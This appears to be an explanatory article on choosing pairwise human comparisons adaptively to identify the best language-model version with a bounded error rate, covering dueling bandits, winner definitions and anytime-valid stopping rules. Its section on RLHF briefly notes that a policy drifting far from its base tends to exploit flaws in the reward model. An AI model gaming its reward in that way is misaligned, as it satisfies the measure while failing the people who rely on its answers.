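# Choosing pairwise human comparisons adaptively to identify the best policy with a fixed error rate

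## The problem of finding the preferred option by noisy comparisons

Identifying the best option from pairwise comparisons is a problem in statistics and machine learning. The aim is to find which of several options people prefer overall by asking them to compare two at a time. Their answers vary from person to person and from one occasion to the next, but the chance of naming the wrong option must not exceed a level set in advance. In the adaptive version, an algorithm chooses each new pair based on the earlier answers and determines when to stop.

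Suppose a team has five versions of a language model and wants to release one. It shows a person a prompt with answers from two of the versions and asks which answer is better. A single vote is weak evidence of which version is better, because people disagree and a weaker version sometimes writes the better answer. The simplest plan, collecting the same number of votes on each of the ten pairs, can waste votes. After a few hundred votes, one version may be losing to all the others while the two leaders are still too close to tell apart. An adaptive procedure would then stop collecting votes on the losing version and compare the leaders instead.

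Companies already compare their language models by popular vote. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public platform that ranks models by its visitors' votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue of its paid evaluation service at $100 million. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4, and argued that a company's score is biased if it tests many variants and discloses only the best result. Noisy scores are also a problem for a team that only wants to choose well. The top score among 27 may belong to a version that happened to get judges who favoured it, and a method that controls the error rate has to allow for this.

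In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) give the usual reasons for asking people to compare options rather than give each a mark out of ten. Absolute ratings can be systematically biased, and reliable ones can be difficult or expensive to get, whereas people often find relative judgments easier.

### Options, preference probabilities and gaps

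The options can be single answers, whole models or, more generally, policies. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation; a language model is a policy because it maps prompts to answers. In a comparison, a judge is asked which of two options they prefer. The preference probability p(i, j) is the chance that option i wins against option j. One of the two has to win, so p(j, i) = 1 − p(i, j). (If judges may declare a tie, counting half a win for each option has the same effect on average as choosing the winner by coin toss.) The table of all these probabilities is the preference matrix. The algorithm starts without this matrix and receives only wins and losses.

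The example from here on is a small matrix comparing three options, A, B and C. Each entry is the probability that the row option beats the column option.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.50 |

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard model, which also assumes that the matrix stays the same throughout and that each answer is independent of the others. These assumptions are reasonable for the team with five model versions if every comparison uses a new prompt and a new judge, both picked at random. The preference probability is then an average over prompts, judges and the randomness in the models' answers. A value of 0.60 could mean either that every judge leans slightly towards A or that 60 per cent of judges firmly prefer A and the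 rest firmly prefer B.

The gap of a pair, Δ(i, j) = p(i, j) − 1/2, is the distance of its preference probability from one half, with a sign to show the direction. In the example, the gaps are 0.10 for A against B, 0.167 for B against C and 0.25 for A against C. Gaps largely determine how hard the problem is. After n comparisons of a close pair, the observed share of wins has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it, and no finite number is enough when the gap is zero.

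Option A beats both of its rivals here, so it is the natural choice. Some matrices contain no option that beats all the others, and then "best" needs a more careful definition.

### What a procedure consists of, and what δ-correct means

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, split a procedure into three parts. The sampling rule picks the next pair to compare, and the stopping rule determines after each comparison whether to continue. Both use only the outcomes seen so far. Once the comparisons end, the decision rule names an option. Because stopping depends on random outcomes, the number of comparisons is also random. The sample complexity is the expected value of this number, or a bound on it that holds with high probability.

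The user supplies a confidence parameter δ, say 0.05. A procedure is δ-correct if it meets two conditions on every instance in the assumed class, where an instance is one possible preference matrix:

- it stops after finitely many comparisons, with probability one;
- the probability that it names a wrong option is at most δ.

The guarantee must hold on every instance in the assumed class, because a procedure that always names A without making any comparisons is never wrong when A is best. The class normally excludes exact ties for first place and may exclude much more, and the guarantee does not apply if the true preference matrix lies outside it. The error rate δ describes the procedure over many runs, so δ = 0.05 means that at most one run in twenty names the wrong option in the long run. The probability that the option named in a particular run is wrong also depends on what one believed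 beforehand, so it can differ from δ.

A δ-correct procedure also cannot have a fixed maximum number of comparisons, unless the assumed class keeps the best option a minimum distance ahead. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace this to continuity. Suppose a procedure for comparing two options, A and B, always stops within 10,000 comparisons. Its probability of naming A is then a continuous function of p(A, B). With δ = 0.05, that probability must be at least 0.95 when p(A, B) is just above one half and at most 0.05 when it is just below, but a continuous function cannot jump like this. So the procedure must be able to run longer as the options get closer.

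### Near-best options, fixed budgets and regret

When two options are nearly equal, it often doesn't matter which one wins, and separating them isn't worth thousands of comparisons. The (ε, δ) guarantee, also called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), therefore only requires the procedure to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, an option that loses to the best one with probability at most 1/2 + ε. In the example, with ε = 0.12, A and B would both be acceptable and only C would be a mistake.

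In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed a guarantee similar to the PAC guarantee. The user states the smallest difference worth detecting, called the "indifference zone", and the guarantee applies whenever the best option leads by more than that. Hong and colleagues point out that a procedure can be right 95 per cent of the time when there is a clear leader and still pick a poor option too often when several good ones are nearly tied for best. The PAC guarantee covers that case as well.

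An alternative is to fix the number of comparisons and make the error probability as small as possible. This is the fixed-budget setting, whereas in the fixed-confidence setting δ is given and the number of comparisons varies. For two options, *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) describes fixed budget as a test with a predetermined sample size, and fixed confidence as a sequential test, in which the data determine when the experiment ends. A team that has already bought 5,000 votes has a fixed-budget problem. It will always be able to select an option at the end, but it can't set the error rate in advance, and if the options are close the selection may be little better than a guess.

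The theory of fixed confidence is also tidier. When options are sampled one at a time and each sample returns a noisy numerical score, every instance has a lower limit on the expected number of samples, and a single algorithm attains that limit on all instances as δ goes to zero. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved for a broad family of score distributions that the fixed-budget problem has no comparable limit that one algorithm attains on every instance once there are three or more options. The proof compares each algorithm with a non-adaptive sampling plan chosen with knowledge of the true scores. For any algorithm, there is some instance on which its error probability shrinks more slowly than under that plan, at no more than 88 per cent of the rate when there are three options.

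The disadvantage of fixed budgets is probably smaller than this suggests. In *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed a method that turns any fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one with the same sample complexity up to logarithmic factors. The results are compatible because the shortfall Goldberger proved grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

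Regret is a different kind of goal, and it makes sense when the comparisons themselves do harm. If a search engine tests two rankings on live users, those users have to put up with whatever it shows them. The usual definition charges each comparison the average of the two options' gaps to the best option i*:

regret = [Δ(i*, i) + Δ(i*, j)] / 2

In the example, comparing B with C incurs a regret of (0.10 + 0.25)/2 = 0.175, comparing A with B incurs 0.05, and comparing A with itself incurs none. An algorithm that keeps regret low therefore ends up comparing A with itself, which provides no information about which option is best. Regret is the wrong objective for a team that wants to identify the best policy reliably at the lowest cost, because reading a bad answer doesn't harm paid judges and every comparison counts the same.

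### Two assumptions about the matrix

With K options, there are K(K − 1)/2 unknown preference probabilities, or 190 for 20 options. Stronger assumptions about how these probabilities are related allow one to infer more from each answer about pairs that no judge has compared.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a great deal. It gives each option i a single number, its utility θᵢ, and makes the preference probability a logistic function of the difference:

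p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The win probabilities depend only on differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility leaves them unchanged. With 20 options, the model therefore has 19 unknowns, instead of the 190 needed to give each pair its own probability. An equivalent form of the model sets the odds that i beats j to exp(θᵢ − θⱼ).

The three-option example fits this model exactly with θ_C = 0, θ_B = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and θ_A = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. The difference between A and B is ln 3 − ln 2 = ln 1.5, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 0.60. Between B and C the difference is ln 2, which gives 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.667. Between A and C it is ln 3, which gives 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The odds of 1.5 for A over B and 2 for B over C multiply to give odds of 3 for A over C. Someone who trusts the model can therefore calculate the result for A against C from the other two, without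 asking any judges to compare A and C.

Strong stochastic transitivity assumes much less. It requires only that one can rank the options so that, whenever i stands above j and j above k,

p(i, k) ≥ max{p(i, j), p(j, k)}

In words, an option's chance of winning never falls as its opponent gets worse. The example satisfies this, since 0.75 is larger than both 0.60 and 0.667. The condition would still hold if A beat C with probability 0.90, but then no utilities could reproduce the matrix under Bradley–Terry. Strong transitivity holds for every Bradley–Terry matrix and for many others.

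Even this milder condition can fail when the order of the options is clear. Bengs and colleagues give a matrix in which the first option beats each of the other two with probability 0.6, while the second always beats the third. The condition fails because the first option beats the third less often than the second does. Something like this could happen with language models if the first version had the better style and the third made a blunder that judges notice only when comparing it with the second version's answer.

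### How preferences ordinarily train a model

Most human comparisons of model answers serve another purpose, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a model on human-written answers. They then have annotators compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model, a network that scores any answer to a prompt, so that the score differences predict the votes through the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally they train the policy to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, which measures how far its answers have drifted. They include the penalty because a policy that drifts too far tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy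 on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods produce a new policy, whereas best-option identification selects an existing one, and the usual pipeline sets no bound δ on the probability of error.

### Origins

The problem is older than machine learning. Hong and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, statisticians could test whether several grains gave the same yield or several drugs the same benefit. When they found a difference, they next needed to know which option was best. Edward Paulson raised this question in 1949, and Bechhofer introduced the indifference zone in 1954. Field and clinical experiments were slow, so experimenters ran them in batches and chose after the last one. From the 1990s, computer simulation made it easy to draw one sample at a time, and sequential procedures, which can use interim results, became the norm. The field is called ranking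 and selection.

Machine learning researchers came to the same question through the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, which is why the literature calls an option an "arm". The gambler in that problem wants to earn as much as possible while learning, whereas the only goal in best-arm identification is to pick the best machine at the end. The research communities seem to have read little of one another's work. According to *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016), researchers derived the long-run difficulty of the problem independently in statistics (beginning with Herman Chernoff in 1959), simulation research (in 2004) and machine learning (in 2016).

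In 2009, Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims brought pairwise comparisons into the bandit literature with "dueling bandits", in which the learner pulls two arms and observes only which one won. Early algorithms mostly aimed at low regret, and many assumed a full ranking of the options with strong stochastic transitivity. Later work also studied δ-correct identification and weakened these assumptions. For models with utilities, Goldberger and Rudi introduced the first algorithm whose expected number of comparisons matches the theoretical minimum as δ goes to zero, in 2026.

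## Which option counts as best

Not every preference matrix has an option that beats all its rivals, as A does in the three-option example. Suppose that a third of judges rank three options X > Y > Z, a third rank them Y > Z > X, and the rest rank them Z > X > Y. The first and last groups both prefer X to Y, so X beats Y with probability 2/3. By the same reasoning, Y beats Z and Z beats X:

| | X | Y | Z |
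|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Y | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| Z | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.50 |

Whichever option the team picks, two thirds of the judges would prefer the same alternative. Each judge ranks the options consistently, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century.

Cycles can also arise when judges agree completely. Suppose all judges would give any particular answer the same grade, but each model's answers vary in quality. The first model's answers are worth 2, 4 or 9 points with equal probability, the second's 1, 6 or 8, and the third's 3, 5 or 7. All three models average 5 points. Yet in five of the nine possible pairings of answers, the first model beats the second, and the same is true of the second against the third and the third against the first. Mathematicians call this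 example "nontransitive dice".

### How often cycles occur

Cycles occur among real language models, but they don't always prevent one model from beating all the others. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena on tasks involving images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp still beat every other model in the comparison. Every other language-model dataset in the paper also had a model that beat all the rest, although the stronger assumptions about the matrix often failed.

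Search engines are a less encouraging case. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) compared 136 ways of ranking search results, estimating each preference probability from 400,000 simulated comparisons. Among 10,000 random subsets of each size, the share with an option that beat all the others fell rapidly as the subsets grew. This result depends on the model of how users click, since the full set of 136 did have such an option under two other click models.

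*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three people rank the options at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of options grows. Real judges agree much more than this, and a cycle among the weaker options doesn't prevent a clear winner. A team with five model versions can therefore reasonably hope for a clear winner, but a team with hundreds of similar variants shouldn't count on one.

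### Four definitions of a winner

The literature has four main definitions of the best option:

| Winner | Definition | Does it exist? | In the cycle above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other option with probability above 1/2 | Not always | None |
| Borda | Has the highest average probability of beating the others | Always, perhaps with ties | All tie at 0.50 |
| Copeland | Beats the largest number of other options | Always, perhaps with ties | All tie with one win |
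| von Neumann | A random mix of options that wins with probability at least 1/2 against any option | Always | Each option with probability 1/3 |

With K options, the Borda score of option i is

b(i) = [sum of p(i, j) over all j ≠ i] / (K − 1)

In the running example, A scores (0.60 + 0.75)/2 = 0.675, B scores (0.40 + 0.667)/2 = 0.533 and C scores (0.25 + 0.333)/2 = 0.292.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, introduced the von Neumann winner. It gives each option i a weight w(i), the probability of choosing it, such that for every opponent j

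sum of w(i) p(i, j) over all i ≥ 1/2

Such weights always exist, which follows from a game in which two players each secretly choose an option and a judge picks the winner. The rules are the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage if both play well. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that choosing at random with some set of weights wins at least half the time against any opponent. A team could use such a mix by assigning each user a version at random, but not if it has to release a single version.

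A Condorcet winner, if there is one, is also the only Copeland winner and the only von Neumann winner, but it is not always the Borda winner.

### Condorcet or Borda?

*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) gives an extreme example of this disagreement. Option c beats every other option with probability 0.51. Option b beats c with probability 0.49 and beats all the rest with certainty. With ten options, c has a Borda score of 0.51, while b scores (0.49 + 8)/9 ≈ 0.94. The Condorcet winner is c, but Jamieson and colleagues argue that b should win, because it does far better than c against the other eight options and loses to c only narrowly.

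Option b is also much easier to identify as the Borda winner than c is as the Condorcet winner. Only c beats b, so a procedure for finding the Condorcet winner can rule out b only by comparing it with c. Detecting a gap of 0.01 with 5 per cent error takes about 15,000 votes, as estimated from Hoeffding's inequality. The Borda scores differ by 0.43, which takes only tens of votes per option to detect. A small error in the estimated matrix could also change the Condorcet winner here, but not the Borda winner.

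Accepting a near-best option doesn't solve the problem. Under the (ε, δ) guarantee with ε = 0.02, any option that loses to c with probability at most 0.52 is acceptable. All ten options meet that condition, including eight that lose to b every time.

The main argument for the Condorcet winner is that people prefer it to each alternative. Zoghi and colleagues consider this a good reason to insist on it whenever it exists. The Borda winner, by contrast, depends on which other options are in the test. If the team removes the eight weak options from the example, c leads b by 0.51 to 0.49. Putting one back raises b's score to 0.745 and returns b to first place.

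Copies of an option can have a similar effect. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, suppose the team adds an exact copy of Z. Y beats both copies, so its Borda score rises to 0.556, while X falls to 0.444 and each copy of Z scores 0.50. Y also becomes the only Copeland winner, with two wins. The von Neumann winner stays essentially the same, since the two copies share Z's probability of 1/3. Dudík and colleagues regard this stability as a major advantage, because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically. It also matters for model testing, where a company may enter many near-copies of one model.

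The Copeland winner is a compromise for cases where no option beats all the others. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) favours it where human judges may find some options equally good. Its weakness is that beating an option with probability 0.51 counts as much as beating it with probability 0.99. It can also lose badly to another option. Dudík and colleagues constructed a five-option matrix whose Copeland winner, also the Borda winner, loses to one rival with probability 0.75. The von Neumann winner for that matrix is an equal mix of three other options.

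How much the choice of definition matters depends on the data. In the search-engine experiment, Zoghi and colleagues found that the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51 per cent of the sampled matrices, but the Copeland winner was part of the von Neumann mix 99.9 per cent of the time.

The Borda winner seems the better choice when the options in the test represent the alternatives users will have, because the Borda score is then a meaningful average. If the set is arbitrary or full of near-copies, the Condorcet winner is safer. The team has to choose between the two before it collects any votes, since δ limits the chance of missing the chosen kind of winner. A procedure for finding a Condorcet winner may never stop if there isn't one.

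### Finding the Borda winner

An advantage of the Borda winner is that ordinary best-arm methods, which were designed for numerical scores, can find it. The Borda reduction makes this possible by comparing option i with an opponent chosen uniformly at random and recording 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Each result is a noisy reading of the option's Borda score, b(i), and the average of these readings approaches b(i). The methods can therefore treat each option as an arm that returns 1 with probability b(i) and 0 otherwise.

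The cost depends on the Borda gaps, g(i) = b(best) − b(i). Jamieson and colleagues give a sufficient number of comparisons, up to a constant factor:

sum over all i other than the best of [1/g(i)²] × log(log(1/g(i)²)/δ)

In the running example, the gaps are 0.142 for B and 0.383 for C, so 1/g² is about 50 for B and 7 for C. Nearly all the comparisons therefore go to separating A from B. If the gaps stay the same as the team adds options, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of options. In 2015, the known methods for finding a Condorcet winner needed a number of comparisons that grew with the square of the number of options. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) achieves linear growth when all the pairwise gaps are equal.

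Jamieson and colleagues also proved that the reduction is close to optimal. If all preference probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8 and nothing else is known about the matrix, every δ-correct procedure needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to log(1/(2δ)) times the sum of 1/g(i)².

Bad options remain useful as opponents, however. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) point out in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* that the Borda winner may depend entirely on comparisons with bad options. A procedure can stop estimating a losing option's own score, but it may still need judges to compare that option with the leaders.

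The reduction also works when each option is a combination of parts. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) studies how to fill several positions from a pool of candidates when judges compare two candidates for one position at a time. The number of possible teams can be enormous, but a team's Borda score is the average of its members' scores in their positions. One can estimate a member's score by comparing them with whoever holds the same position in a randomly drawn team.

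The algorithm repeatedly finds the team that looks best on current estimates. It then lowers the estimates for that team's members and raises all the others, each by its margin of error, and checks whether a different team could now win. If so, it collects another vote on the most uncertain point of difference between the two teams. To find the exact winner, the algorithm starts with a loose accuracy target and halves it each round, dividing δ among the rounds to keep the total error within the limit. It stops when the original team still ties for first under the adjusted estimates. The definitions can disagree here too. In one small example, the Borda winner scores 0.64 and the Condorcet winner scores 0.615.

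### Using a few informative opponents

The Borda reduction requires many more comparisons when two leaders differ against only a few opponents. Suppose two leaders among 101 options are evenly matched and have identical records except against one opponent, which the first beats with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7. Averaged over 100 opponents, this difference of 0.2 shrinks to a Borda gap of 0.002. The factor 1/g² is then 250,000, whereas it would be 25 if we knew which opponent to use.

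Jamieson and colleagues therefore assume sparsity, meaning that a small number k of opponents accounts for most of the difference between the best option and each close rival. More precisely, they add the differences against the k most revealing opponents to the difference in the direct comparison. The differences against any k other opponents, ignoring their signs, must total at most a third of that sum.

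Their algorithm, Successive Elimination with Comparison Sparsity (SECS), draws a random opponent in each round and compares all the remaining options with it. It eliminates an option in either of two cases:

- its average score is clearly below another option's;
- it is clearly behind another option when one counts only their direct comparison and the k opponents against which their records differ most.

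The second test can be delayed until the first has removed the options with large gaps. SECS stops when one option is left.

For close rivals, the second test can reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about n/(k + 1)², where n is the number of options. With the recommended k = 5, the theorem therefore gives no reduction unless there are more than 36 options. If the sparsity assumption is false, the second test might eliminate the best option.

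In simulations with 10 to 80 options, the number of comparisons SECS needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of options, n, while the number for the plain Borda reduction grew roughly in proportion to n². On two sets of web-search data, SECS needed as few as half the comparisons that the Borda reduction did and never chose the wrong option. These results are encouraging but limited, because Jamieson and colleagues replaced a constant of 6 in the second test with 1/2, which made elimination easier but invalidated the theorem's guarantee. They also removed an option from one dataset because its score was extremely close to the best, and near-ties are the hardest cases. That dataset had no Condorcet winner, and the Condorcet winner in the other dataset came second by Borda score.

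### When the definitions agree

Under the Bradley–Terry model, all four definitions select the same option. If option i has a higher utility than option j, then i beats j with probability above one half and is more likely than j to beat any third option, because the win probability rises with the difference in utilities. So the option with the highest utility beats each of the others with probability above one half and has the highest Borda score. In the running example, A is the Condorcet winner, has the highest Borda score (0.675) and the most wins (two), and has probability one in the von Neumann winner. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, note that the Borda order also matches the assumed ranking under strong stochastic transitivity.

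Fitting the model when it is wrong amounts to choosing the Borda winner. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for reward models trained on people whose preferences differ in ways the data don't record. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting utilities make each option's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one. A higher utility always means a higher predicted average, so the utilities rank the options by Borda score. In the ten-option example, such a reward model would rank b above c.

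This result assumes unlimited votes and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. The choice of pairs to compare also matters. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that if some pairs are never compared, win rates can rank versions differently from their utilities even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. For instance, a mediocre version that has faced only weak opponents will have a high win rate.

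## Stopping rules that hold the error rate

Suppose the team has narrowed its choice to A and B. After each vote it computes the ordinary 95 per cent interval for p(A, B), which is the observed share of wins plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it stops as soon as the interval excludes one half. When A and B are close, this procedure names the wrong option far more than 5 per cent of the time, so it is not δ-correct with δ = 0.05.

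### Why repeated checking raises the error

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval misses the true value about 5 per cent of the time when it is checked once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Each further check raises the chance of at least one miss, though by much less than 5 percentage points, because successive checks share most of their data.

Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, measured the effect in simulated surveys where people choose between two political candidates with randomly varied attributes. The simulated respondents chose by coin toss, so no attribute mattered. The researchers ran an ordinary 5 per cent test every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35 per cent of 1,000 runs, it falsely detected an effect of the candidate's region. A test designed for continuous monitoring did so in fewer than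 5 per cent of runs. The figure depends on the schedule of checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports 37.6 per cent for 100 checks in a simulated school trial.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the false-positive rate reaches 100 per cent when there is no limit on the sample size. If p(A, B) is exactly one half, the observed share keeps fluctuating around one half and will eventually be more than 1.96 standard errors away. The final data may look normal, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that one needs to know how the experimenter decided to stop to spot the problem.

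In a choice between two options, a false positive does harm only if it favours the worse one. If A is only slightly better than B, false positives favour each option about equally often. A false-positive rate of 35 per cent then means a wrong choice in roughly 17 per cent of runs, and with unlimited votes the share of wrong choices approaches 50 per cent.

### From one check to every check

Hoeffding's inequality is the usual starting point for a valid rule. For a number of comparisons n fixed in advance, it limits the chance that the observed share p̂ exceeds the true probability p by r or more:

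P(p̂ − p ≥ r) ≤ exp(−2nr²)

The same limit applies to errors in the other direction. If the team somehow knew that the gap between A and B was 0.10, it could collect n votes and name the majority choice. This goes wrong only if the observed share is off by at least 0.10, so the team needs exp(−2n × 0.01) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 20/0.02 ≈ 150. (The inequality is cautious. A calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 65.)

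In practice the team doesn't know the gap. If it were 0.05, the majority of 150 votes would favour the wrong option about 11 per cent of the time.

To allow a check after every vote, one can divide δ among the checks. The check after n votes gets the share

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The probability that at least one check goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, an argument known as the union bound. Setting the two-sided Hoeffding limit, 2exp(−2nr²), equal to δₙ gives the margin of error

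rₙ = √[ln(π²n²/(3δ)) / (2n)]

With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval p̂ ± rₙ contains p after every vote, however long the run. Statisticians call such a series of intervals a confidence sequence. The team can check the interval as often as it likes and stop for any reason, including a budget cut. According to *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020), a guarantee for all times at once is equivalent to a guarantee at whatever time the experimenter chooses to stop. The guarantee also covers an earlier time that the experimenter picks afterwards.

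This first version needs many votes. If A's share stays at 60 per cent, the team can stop once rₙ is below 0.10, which means ln(π²n²/0.15) < 0.02n. That first happens at n = 889, where the left side is 17.77 and the right side is 17.78. Dividing δ differently doesn't help much. The test in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* allots δ/(n(n + 1)) to the nth check and would stop after 861 votes.

The union bound counts the error risk of neighbouring checks separately, although they share nearly all their data. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) derives a tighter bound by dividing the run into stretches of increasing length and allocating part of δ to each. With the paper's simplest formula, the run in this example would stop after 416 votes. A more elaborate method keeps the intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones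 while the sample size grows 100,000-fold.

### The confidence-bound rule for several options

With more than two options, the team keeps a separate interval for each pair. Let L(i, j) be the lower end of the interval for p(i, j). The confidence-bound rule is to stop when some option i has

L(i, j) > 1/2 for every rival j

and to name that option. (If the team assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, it can also find the winner by eliminating all the others.)

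The intervals must hold for all pairs together, so each pair gets only part of δ. Five model versions make ten pairs, and an equal division leaves 0.005 for each. This requires few extra votes because δ appears only inside a logarithm. If one version in a pair steadily wins 60 per cent of the votes, the union-bound interval for that pair excludes one half after 1,017 votes instead of 889.

Each pair can have a larger share of δ because the rule can select a wrong option i only if the interval for i against the true winner is wrong. Only K − 1 pairs include the true winner, so each pair can have δ/(K − 1), even though the team doesn't know which pairs those are. For five versions, this reduces 1,017 to 966. In *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals*, Kaufmann and Koolen (2018) use a similar argument for options that return numerical scores.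 They warn that the error limit then applies only to the choice of winner, not to all the intervals at once.

In the three-option example, each pair gets δ/2 = 0.025. If the observed shares stay at their true values, the team needs about 930 comparisons of A with B, 115 of A with C, and none of B with C.

The rule remains valid when an algorithm chooses the pairs based on earlier answers. It is as if each pair had a pile of sealed answers. The algorithm decides which pile to draw from next, but it can't see or change the answers left in the piles. Each interval holds for any number of answers drawn from its pile, so it doesn't matter how the algorithm arrived at that number.

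### Ville's inequality and a better rule for one pair

A rule based on likelihood ratios needs fewer comparisons, and a betting game shows why it is valid. A gambler starts with $1 and, on each comparison of A with B, bets 60 per cent of the money on A and 40 per cent on B, at odds that are fair if p(A, B) = 1/2. A win for A multiplies the money by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If p(A, B) is 1/2, the average multiplier is exactly 1. After n comparisons, the gambler's money equals the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed answers if p(A, B) = 0.6 divided by their probability if p(A, B) = 0.5.

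It is hard to get rich in a fair game. Ville's inequality makes this precise for any quantity M that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't rise on average, whatever has happened so far:

P(Mₙ ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 1/δ. The game is fair, so the expected fortune after n rounds is still 1. If the gambler has quit by then, the fortune is at least 1/δ, so the probability of having quit times 1/δ can't exceed 1. That probability is therefore at most δ for every n. With δ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever turning $1 into $20 if the options are tied, so reaching $20 is good evidence that they aren't.

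If A's share stays at 60 per cent, this gambler reaches $20 after 149 comparisons. But the strategy depends on guessing 60 per cent in advance. If A wins 55 per cent of the time instead, the gains and losses almost cancel, and the fortune slowly shrinks in the long run.

The remedy is to divide the $1 evenly among gamblers who between them bet on every value q from 0 to 1. If A has won S of n comparisons, their combined fortune is

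Mₙ(1/2) = ∫ q^S (1 − q)^(n−S) dq / (1/2)^n = 2^n / [(n + 1) × C(n, S)]

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and C(n, S) is the number of ways to choose S items from n. The factor n + 1 appears because an even spread over q makes every number of wins from 0 to n equally likely, as *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) explains. The method comes from the statistician Herbert Robbins, who published it in 1970. The rule is to stop when Mₙ(1/2) ≥ 1/δ and name the option with more wins.

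Ville's inequality shows what happens at an exact tie, but the team needs a guarantee for when one option is better. Suppose A is better, so that p > 1/2, and put the true p in the denominator:

Mₙ(p) = ∫ q^S (1 − q)^(n−S) dq / [p^S (1 − p)^(n−S)]

1. For each q, the next answer multiplies the ratio by q/p with probability p, and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. The average multiplier is q + (1 − q) = 1.
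2. Mₙ(p) is therefore a fair game, and by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.
3. Suppose the rule wrongly names B after n comparisons. Then Mₙ(1/2) ≥ 1/δ, and A's observed share is below one half.
4. The true p is on the other side of one half from the observed share, so it explains the answers even less well than p = 1/2 does. The denominator of Mₙ(p) is smaller than that of Mₙ(1/2), and so Mₙ(p) is also at least 1/δ.
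5. By step 2, this happens with probability at most δ.

The same argument works if B is better. An entirely different kind of method is unlikely to help, because *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* proves that every always-valid method that can't be uniformly improved relies on fair games of this kind.

### What the rules cost for A against B

After 60 wins in 100 comparisons, the ordinary 95 per cent interval runs from 0.504 to 0.696. This excludes 0.5, so a team that trusted the interval would stop. The mixture ratio at that point is 0.91, which means the answers are slightly more probable under a tie than under the even spread over q. If the win share stays at 60 per cent, the ratio reaches 18.8 after 275 comparisons and 20.6 after 280, which is above the threshold of 20.

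| Rule, with δ = 0.05 and a steady 60 per cent share | Stops after | Valid if checked after every vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval | about 95 | No |
| Hoeffding, gap known to be 0.10 | 150 | No, one check only |
| Hoeffding with a share of δ for each check | 889 | Yes |
| Simple formula from Howard and colleagues | 416 | Yes |
| Uniform-mixture likelihood ratio | 280 | Yes |

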